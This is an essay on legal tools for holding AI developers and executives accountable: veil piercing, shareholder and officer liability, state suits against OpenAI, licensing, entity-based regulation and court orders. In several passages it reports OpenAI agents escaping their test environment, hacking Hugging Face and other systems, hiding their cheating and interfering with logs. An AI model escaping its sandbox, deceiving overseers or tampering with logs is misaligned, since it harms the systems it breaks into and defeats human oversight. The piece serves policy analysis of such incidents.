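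American courts occasionally set limited liability aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. One version is the instrumentality test, which a New York court set out in 1936 in a case about a parent company and its subsidiary. The claimant must show that:

1. the parent dominated the subsidiary's finances, policy and practice so completely that, in the transaction at issue, the subsidiary had "no separate mind, will or existence of its own";
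2. the parent used that control to commit a fraud or other wrong against the claimant;
3. the control and the wrong caused the claimant's loss.

A supporter of the composite tool view would say that no company has a mind or will of its own. The test for piercing the corporate veil treats a company that lacks these as an exception, and even then requires the parent to have misused its control. Because the test concerns abuse of the company form, the danger of the business is irrelevant to it.

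In 1966, New York's highest court ruled that the owner of a taxi company was not personally liable for an injury merely because the company had too little money to cover it. One of the company's taxis had run over John Walkovszky. The company had two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000, and its owner had split his fleet among ten such companies.

An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest experiments into a subsidiary with $5 million. If the subsidiary kept its own accounts and made its own decisions, a court would probably not hold the parent liable under the instrumentality test, even if the experiments could disable a hospital. The parent would face a much greater risk of liability if it emptied the subsidiary's bank account after an accident. Courts in some states give more weight to inadequate funding than New York's did.

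A parent company can be liable for its own conduct without veil piercing. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent could owe the cost of cleaning up a subsidiary's chemical plant if the parent itself had managed the plant's pollution. The UK Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, in a case Zambian villagers brought against the mining company Vedanta over a subsidiary's copper mine. It held that a parent may owe a duty of care to the mine's neighbours, depending on how far it controlled or supervised the mine's operations. This direct liability fits the composite tool view much better than the instrumentality test does, because it depends on who was using the plant or the mine.

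### Making shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed keeping limited liability for contracts but making shareholders cover unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holdings. Their reason was that a bank lending to a risky company can charge more interest or ask the owners for a guarantee, while a stranger whom the company injures has had no chance to bargain.

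Take the company with $10 million in assets that owes its victims $50 million. A shareholder with 1% would lose her $100,000 investment and owe another $400,000, which is 1% of the $40 million shortfall. A founder with 20% would owe $8 million. Neither would have to cover a shareholder who couldn't pay, so nobody would need to investigate the other shareholders' wealth.

Shareholders might sell as soon as they heard of an accident. The proposal would therefore place liability on whoever owned the shares when the claims were filed or when managers first knew that claims were very likely, whichever came first.

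Critics doubted that shareholder liability would work. Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that risky shares would end up with investors whom courts could not reach or who had no assets to collect. Janet Cooper Alexander pointed out that a state court may have no power over a shareholder who lives elsewhere and has never dealt with the state. Collecting $400 each from 100,000 people would also be expensive.

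California has tried something similar. Until 1931, shareholders there owed a proportionate share of their company's debts, including ordinary commercial ones. A 2003 study by Mark Weinstein found no sign that share prices rose when the state adopted limited liability, which suggests the old rule had not troubled investors much. But investors then could not move their money abroad as quickly as they can now.

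The practical objections are weaker for some AI companies, because a few large investors own much of the stock. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's main business after the restructuring of October 2025. If that business left $40 billion of damages unpaid, Microsoft, which a court could easily find, would alone owe $10.8 billion. The rule would give Microsoft a strong reason to ask how OpenAI tests its models.

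Some libertarians object in principle to holding people liable merely because they own part of a company. The legal theorist Stephan Kinsella argues that responsibility comes from what people do, not from what they own, because only people commit wrongs. In his view, buying shares injures nobody, so a shareholder is liable only if she directs the wrong or helps to commit it.

The composite tool view blames the people who use the company, so it has to accept that shareholdings are a poor measure of blame. A founder with a majority of the votes controls the company even if he owns only a tenth of the stock, while a saver with a few shares through a pension fund has no control. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, which divides liability in proportion to shareholdings, could therefore charge a passive fund more than the founder.

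But they aimed to make investors bear the cost of the risks those investors profit from, not to measure blame. A tiger's keeper similarly pays for injuries the animal causes even when the keeper is not at fault. Kinsella would reject that reasoning for anyone who has done no wrong. People who accept strict liability for keepers need another reason to spare shareholders, and the strongest is that small investors have little influence over what the company does.

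### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida is testing how far a chief executive can be held liable for his own conduct. On 1 June 2026 it sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Altman, in state court. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four rely on Florida's statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices, including one about collecting data from children under 13. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

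Nine of the ten counts name Altman. The exception, fraudulent misrepresentation, relies on safety claims that the company published. Florida seeks damages, a permanent injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the penalties could reach $200 million. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) notes that statutes like Florida's often don't require proof that particular people suffered harm.

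The case against Altman depends on what he did as chief executive. According to the complaint, he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went ahead. The state's most specific allegation is that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to a day before Google released a competing model, and cut months of testing to one week. Altman himself allegedly overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

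The allegation that he overruled the safety staff matters far more than the complaint's pages on former colleagues' opinions of his honesty. A Florida appeal court held in 2008 that individuals can be liable under the trade practices statute if they took a direct part in the improper dealings, and overruling the safety staff would meet that test. The state would still have to link the decision to harm in Florida, and Adam Raine, one of the GPT-4o users listed in the complaint, lived in California.

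Altman lives in California too, which gives him another possible defence. In 1993 Florida's highest court refused to let a woman assaulted at a convenience store sue the chain's chief executive in Florida over decisions he made in Texas for the company. The court left an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct. Since the fraud count doesn't name Altman, Florida may have to rely on the claim that he took part in deceiving consumers.

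The only ruling in the suit so far concerns which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy. In July the state asked Judge Aileen Cannon to send it back (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). She did so in September because she concluded that her court lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

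On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, quotes the motion's argument that OpenAI and Altman had publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not for one company, according to Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. No court appears to have ruled on the request.

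Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the order to bind Altman as well as OpenAI. A Florida injunction against a company already binds officers who know about it, so the main effect of naming Altman is that the order could still bind him if he left OpenAI.

### Who really pays

A company's chief executive may gain more from a risk than she stands to lose. Suppose that cutting safety tests raises the chance of a disaster from 0.5% to 2%, and that beating a rival to market would add $20 million to the value of her shares. If she would personally owe $100 million after a disaster, the extra risk costs her $1.5 million on average, so she would still cut the tests. A salaried safety manager who has no shares but could lose a $2 million house faces a smaller expected loss, $30,000, but gets nothing in return. Personal liability could therefore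 lead the manager to quit without deterring the chief executive.

In practice the chief executive might not pay even the $1.5 million. A Delaware company can reimburse officers for damages they owe to outsiders if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving the company's interests. It can also buy them insurance for losses it may not reimburse. *Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reports only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies paid out of their own pockets.

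Prison sentences and bans on running companies, which British courts can impose on unfit directors for up to 15 years, are harder to pass on to someone else than other penalties. They are also the hardest to justify against someone who made an honest mistake, so they should require clear proof of what the person knew or ignored.

Personal liability can fall on the wrong person. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver but none of the people who had designed the tests. The responsible officer doctrine reduces this risk by basing liability on a person's authority to prevent the violation, but a company might respond by giving a junior manager a senior title without any real authority.

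British financial regulators make banks record in advance which senior manager is responsible for what. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the main supplier properly. An AI company could keep a similar record of who can approve a release, who can stop a test and who has overruled a warning.

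Personal liability could not replace company liability, even if the record were perfect. It gives victims nothing when everyone was careful, and individuals have too little money to compensate for the largest harms. A founder worth $100 billion could cover only a fifth of a $500 billion disaster. Companies and their insurers have to provide most of the compensation, while personal liability is more useful for influencing the few people who can delay a release.

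### Whether managers' fault will matter less

Petrin expects the law to move away from personal liability. As AI systems take over more decisions, he argues, managers' own contributions will matter less, and it may eventually make little sense to insist on a human decision-maker. He would make companies answer for their own failures and reduce managers' personal liability, and he leaves open whether that liability will remain relevant. Managers would be stewards, responsible for making sure suitable systems and controls are in place.

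The composite tool view implies the reverse, since its supporters think controllers' duties grow as software replaces staff.

The two positions are closer than they look. Park's conviction depended on his failure to make sure that Acme's system for keeping rats out of the warehouse worked, though he didn't let them in himself. This is much like a steward's failure in Petrin's sense. Managers who make fewer decisions can still be personally at fault for a bad system, so the first half of Petrin's forecast doesn't establish the second.

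Petrin's argument is stronger for companies that no human fully understands. A chief executive might truthfully say that AI managers approved a dangerous experiment in seconds and that she could not have stopped it. If being unable to intervene were a complete defence, executives could avoid liability by handing over control. Courts could prevent this by asking whether she could have kept a means of stopping the system when she put it in charge.

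## Licences, supervision and court orders aimed at the company

The threat of personal liability may persuade an executive to keep a way of stopping a dangerous system, but somebody still has to check that the shutdown method works. Governments often regulate dangerous tools before an accident happens. They license a tool's users, inspect the tool and order it out of use if it is unsafe. The table shows what each of these measures would mean for an AI company.

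| | Licence | Inspection | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it?** | Starting or changing a risky activity | A fixed schedule, a complaint or an incident | A serious incident or a broken condition of the licence |
| **What must the company show?** | That it has tested the system and can pay for harm | That it follows its own safety procedures and that they work | That it has corrected the fault |
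| **Who checks?** | A regulator, with outside experts if necessary | Officials or independent auditors who can see logs and question staff | The regulator or a court |
| **What happens on failure?** | The company may not start | The company faces a deadline, a fine or tighter limits | The company stays out of that activity |

No American law appears to require a licence to train or release a general-purpose AI model, but a company needs one to run driverless cars in California.

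### Waymo's permit

California grants permission to self-driving car companies in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one. Light-duty vehicles must cover at least 50,000 miles in each of these stages before the company can apply to offer a commercial service.

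The company also has to submit a safety case, a document giving evidence that its vehicles are safe. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the safety case must cover at least 14 areas. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates it and may bring in outside experts. The company must also prove that it could pay damages, for example through insurance or a bond, and it needs new approval for certain changes, such as a different level of automation. The DMV can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules do not define.

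On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). Waymo must now show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV has given no date for finishing its review (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

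Nobody was hurt in either incident, so a claim for damages would have achieved little. The DMV could act because Waymo needed its permission to operate, and because Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and reported more than a dozen similar incursions in June. The DMV left the rest of the permit in place, so the cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

Even a limited ban may lead to more injury crashes. Waymo says its cars are involved in 82% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have ten over the freeway miles that Waymo's cars would have driven without the ban. At Waymo's reported rate, its cars would have about two, so the ban would lead to about eight more if every passenger switched to a human driver. But the 82% figure is an average over all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of how safe the cars are when they enter a lane full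 of road workers.

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to resume the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the timeline alleged in a later lawsuit. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software tool by 26 May and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. Under a permit like Waymo's, a regulator could have suspended the tests until OpenAI explained how the agents had got out and showed that they could not do so again.

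That would have worked only if the regulator had known about the earlier escape and had staff who understood the explanation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing. An inspector would have to test whether those monitors notice an escape, rather than accept the company's word that they are running.

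### Why the size of a model is a poor trigger

The DMV can easily tell which companies run driverless cars. For general-purpose AI, legislators first have to decide which companies to supervise, and many have started with the amount of computing used to train a model.

California's SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Legislators later narrowed it to models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

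That month OpenAI released early versions of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did better on many tasks when given more time to think, so its abilities depended on the computing it used while running as well as on its training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold, and that dozens or hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as a single large one.

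Training compute is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing that generated a model's training data, or a failed training run that engineers restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. A large model might also design a much more efficient successor that falls below the threshold. Each state could settle these questions differently, and developers would have reason to choose whichever method kept them under the threshold.

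Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. But developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, much as the fear of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating incidents. Rules on how people use AI can place duties on businesses that have little control over the model. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a small business might have needed them just to advertise a job on social media. Such a business could do little about a model that its developer had trained to deceive people.

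### Supervising the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of its own features rather than those of a particular model or use. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose a different figure, or count only spending on computing.

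Some writers compare AI with banking and insurance. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. With banks, they supervise the company itself, because bad management can quickly make a safe product risky. A developer that offers its model as a service is more like the bank, because it can change the model or neglect its monitoring at any time.

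Some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from a particular model. A company might fail to vet its engineers, let a foreign government steal an algorithm or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. The Hugging Face incident also supports the case for supervising the company, because it involved an unreleased model, missing safeguards and a testing environment that leaked. A law that took effect only when a company released a model would have applied too late.

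Once the trigger has determined which companies to regulate, lawmakers must still decide what to require of them. The lightest option Ball and Ramakrishnan describe is regular disclosure of new capabilities and of the company's precautions. A stricter law might require independent auditors and a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would treat AI companies like nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. They do not choose between these options and say they may disagree about them.

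Regular disclosure has a practical advantage over reports on each new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so it is often unclear when one counts as new. If a company has to report every three months on everything it trains, stores or runs, nobody needs to decide which models are new.

Company-level regulation is the form of regulation closest to the composite tool view, because the regulator examines the people, rules and machines together. It can act on a reckless release schedule as well as on a particular model.

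### Ways around a spending threshold

A company that spends $2.4 billion a year on AI could divide the work among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such tricks. Of the methods they mention, the common control test from banking regulation seems the most useful, because a regulator can add up the spending of companies under the same control. Piercing the corporate veil would usually require proof of abuse. Neither method would help much if three independent companies each spent $800 million and shared their results.

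Newcomers are a bigger problem. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, an AI system that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost about $37 million in three years. Many companies could then build it while spending far less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread this way. They still favour supervising the leading companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first, and spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A spending threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find new dangers, but legislators would need separate rules for known ones, such as help with making a pathogen.

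A high threshold protects start-ups, but it may still favour the largest companies over the next largest. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 2% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion a year, but 0.1% for one that spends $20 billion. A company just under the threshold might also put off hiring researchers to stay below it. Legislators could reduce both effects by adding duties gradually as spending rises. A licence would favour established companies more than a disclosure requirement would, because a newcomer might have to wait months for approval while its rivals were selling.

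### What companies must do now

California replaced the vetoed bill with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*). It combines the two kinds of trigger, because the fullest duties apply only to a developer that has trained a very large model and has large revenues. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar pattern. The EU AI Act sets duties for each general-purpose model that poses what it calls systemic risk.

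| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Training above 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Much the same | Presumed for models above 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state risk assessments | Publish safety protocols and follow them | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure |
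| **Reporting incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European penalty would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's penalty for a single violation. European officials can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

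SB 53's revenue test leaves out well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. One with $2 billion from investors would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger but escape California's fullest duties.

California's bill also sets no minimum level of safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it only requires developers to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that the bill also protects whistleblowers, who may be the first to notice that a company's published account is untrue.

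Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Of the provisions in these laws, that ban came closest to a licensing condition, although the developer would have judged its own model first. Legislators dropped the ban in later negotiations with the governor.

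### An incident that nobody had to report

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the new state laws required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. According to Slabe, they concluded that the laws arguably did not. A California emergency services official told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

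The wording of SB 53 explains why. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion injured nobody. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did use deception. Liu reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators the agents had spent days hiding their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs. But a company's lawyers can still dispute whether an incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

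European law has left gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that OpenAI did not report an earlier attack by its agents on RubyGems, a software repository, and has not said whether it reported the agents' breach of an Australian health portal. The article suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason.

A better trigger for reporting would be loss of control. A developer would report whenever an agent left its test environment or entered a system without permission, even if nobody was hurt. Airlines and reactor operators already report many events that injure no one. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's lawsuit. If a regulator had known about even a few of those cases before July, it would have had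 good reason to inspect the company.

### Congress and the states

Congress may replace these state laws before they have much effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but he cannot cancel them by himself.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits, and would override state laws on those subjects. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would override. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate deployers and set rules for the AI they buy.

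One national set of rules would spare developers from filing different reports in every state, and mandatory audits would go further than SB 53. But according to the essay, the bill has a serious drafting flaw because nothing in it makes the override of state law depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the duty to publish reports as a violation of free speech, the override could survive and leave developers with no such duty under federal or state law. Adding one sentence to the bill would fix this.

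Solender reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI systems, and that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September. Congress does not appear to have enacted that programme or the FRONTIER Act or the Senate's proposed duty of care.

Companies are also challenging state laws in court. Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and a judge barred the state from enforcing it while the case continues. In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a much narrower one, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The new law gives people notice, explanations and a right to appeal when software helps decide whether they get a job, a loan or a home.

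### Orders to stop

A court can restrain a company without new legislation. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants an injunction rather than damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit relies on California's anti-hacking statute and its law on unfair business practices. OpenAI calls it "completely without merit".

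LASST must show that it was itself harmed. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that diverting staff time can be enough.

The order might achieve less than LASST hopes. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. But OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. Unless a court treats the agents' knowledge as the company's, the same failure could happen again without OpenAI breaking the order. California's AB 316 does not settle whose knowledge counts, because it only stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

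A judge could write an order that is easier to enforce. It might forbid OpenAI from testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards removed unless the test computers have no route to the internet, and require an outside expert to check those computers after any escape. If OpenAI broke the order, the judge could hold it in contempt and impose fines that grew every day, without waiting for another victim to prove a loss.

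California's attorney general made broader claims on 16 November, in a suit alleging public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation. The number of violations would not affect an injunction, but it would determine the penalties. These would come to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

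OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. That is a good reason to prefer rules for all large developers over a separate court order for each one, though it doesn't excuse OpenAI.

### What the public loses

A narrow court order can have almost no effect on the public. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and the judge ordered that it stay locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Nobody else lost access, and damages could not have protected her before that hearing.

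Shutting down a whole service would affect its users far more than an order confined to tests on connected computers. If 100 million people each get 50 cents' worth of benefit a day from a chatbot, closing it for 60 days would make them lose $3 billion worth of benefit, and some might turn to a less careful competitor. The narrower order would leave them with the existing service, although it might delay the next model. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards falls between the two.

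Some senators also fear that restrictions would help China overtake the United States. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Ernst's worry is a reasonable objection to a long halt in development, but a weak objection to making a company disconnect its test computers.

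### Probation and dissolution

A federal court can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years. The company may have to build a compliance programme, report on its progress and let outsiders examine its records. Slabe adds that a court could order it to withhold one of a model's capabilities. A judge could therefore supervise an AI company as closely as a regulator, but only after a conviction.

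Probation does not always make a company safer. PG&E was already on probation for pipeline safety crimes when its power line started the Camp Fire in 2018. Judge William Alsup later ordered it to follow the rules on clearing trees near its lines and barred it from paying dividends until it did. When the five-year probation ended in January 2022, he called the company a "continuing menace to California". A judge with a small staff could not inspect a vast electrical network, and would probably find an AI company even harder to supervise because its models change much faster than power lines.

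The most drastic order is dissolution, which ends the company's existence as a legal person. State attorneys general can ask a court to dissolve a company that has seriously abused its powers, but courts rarely agree. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the state seek the dissolution of the National Rifle Association over its leaders' alleged misuse of money, partly because less drastic remedies were available.

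Dissolution would stop a company's directors from using that company again, which damages cannot do. But others could still buy its assets and hire its staff. In 1890 New York's highest court upheld the dissolution of a sugar refiner that had joined an illegal monopoly. Within a year the monopoly had reorganised as a New Jersey company. If a court dissolved an AI developer, its creditors would want to sell the model weights, and the engineers could all join the buyer. To remove a dangerous model, the court would have to order the company to delete it. The Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with customers' pictures.

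Dissolution would also hurt innocent customers. Banking law offers a better approach, which removes the people in charge but keeps a useful service running. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, federal officials moved its deposits to a temporary bank and replaced its chief executive. Customers could access all their money on Monday. Legislators could similarly let an official take over an AI company that repeatedly lost control of its models. The official would keep the existing service running but stop dangerous tests and new training until an inspector was satisfied.

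A government official would find it harder to run a frontier AI developer than a bank. Federal officials have taken over hundreds of failed banks, but no one has done this with a frontier AI developer. The official would also depend on engineers who could resign. The government would gain control of some of the most powerful AI systems in the world, so legislators would need to limit how long it could keep that control and forbid it to use the systems for its own purposes.
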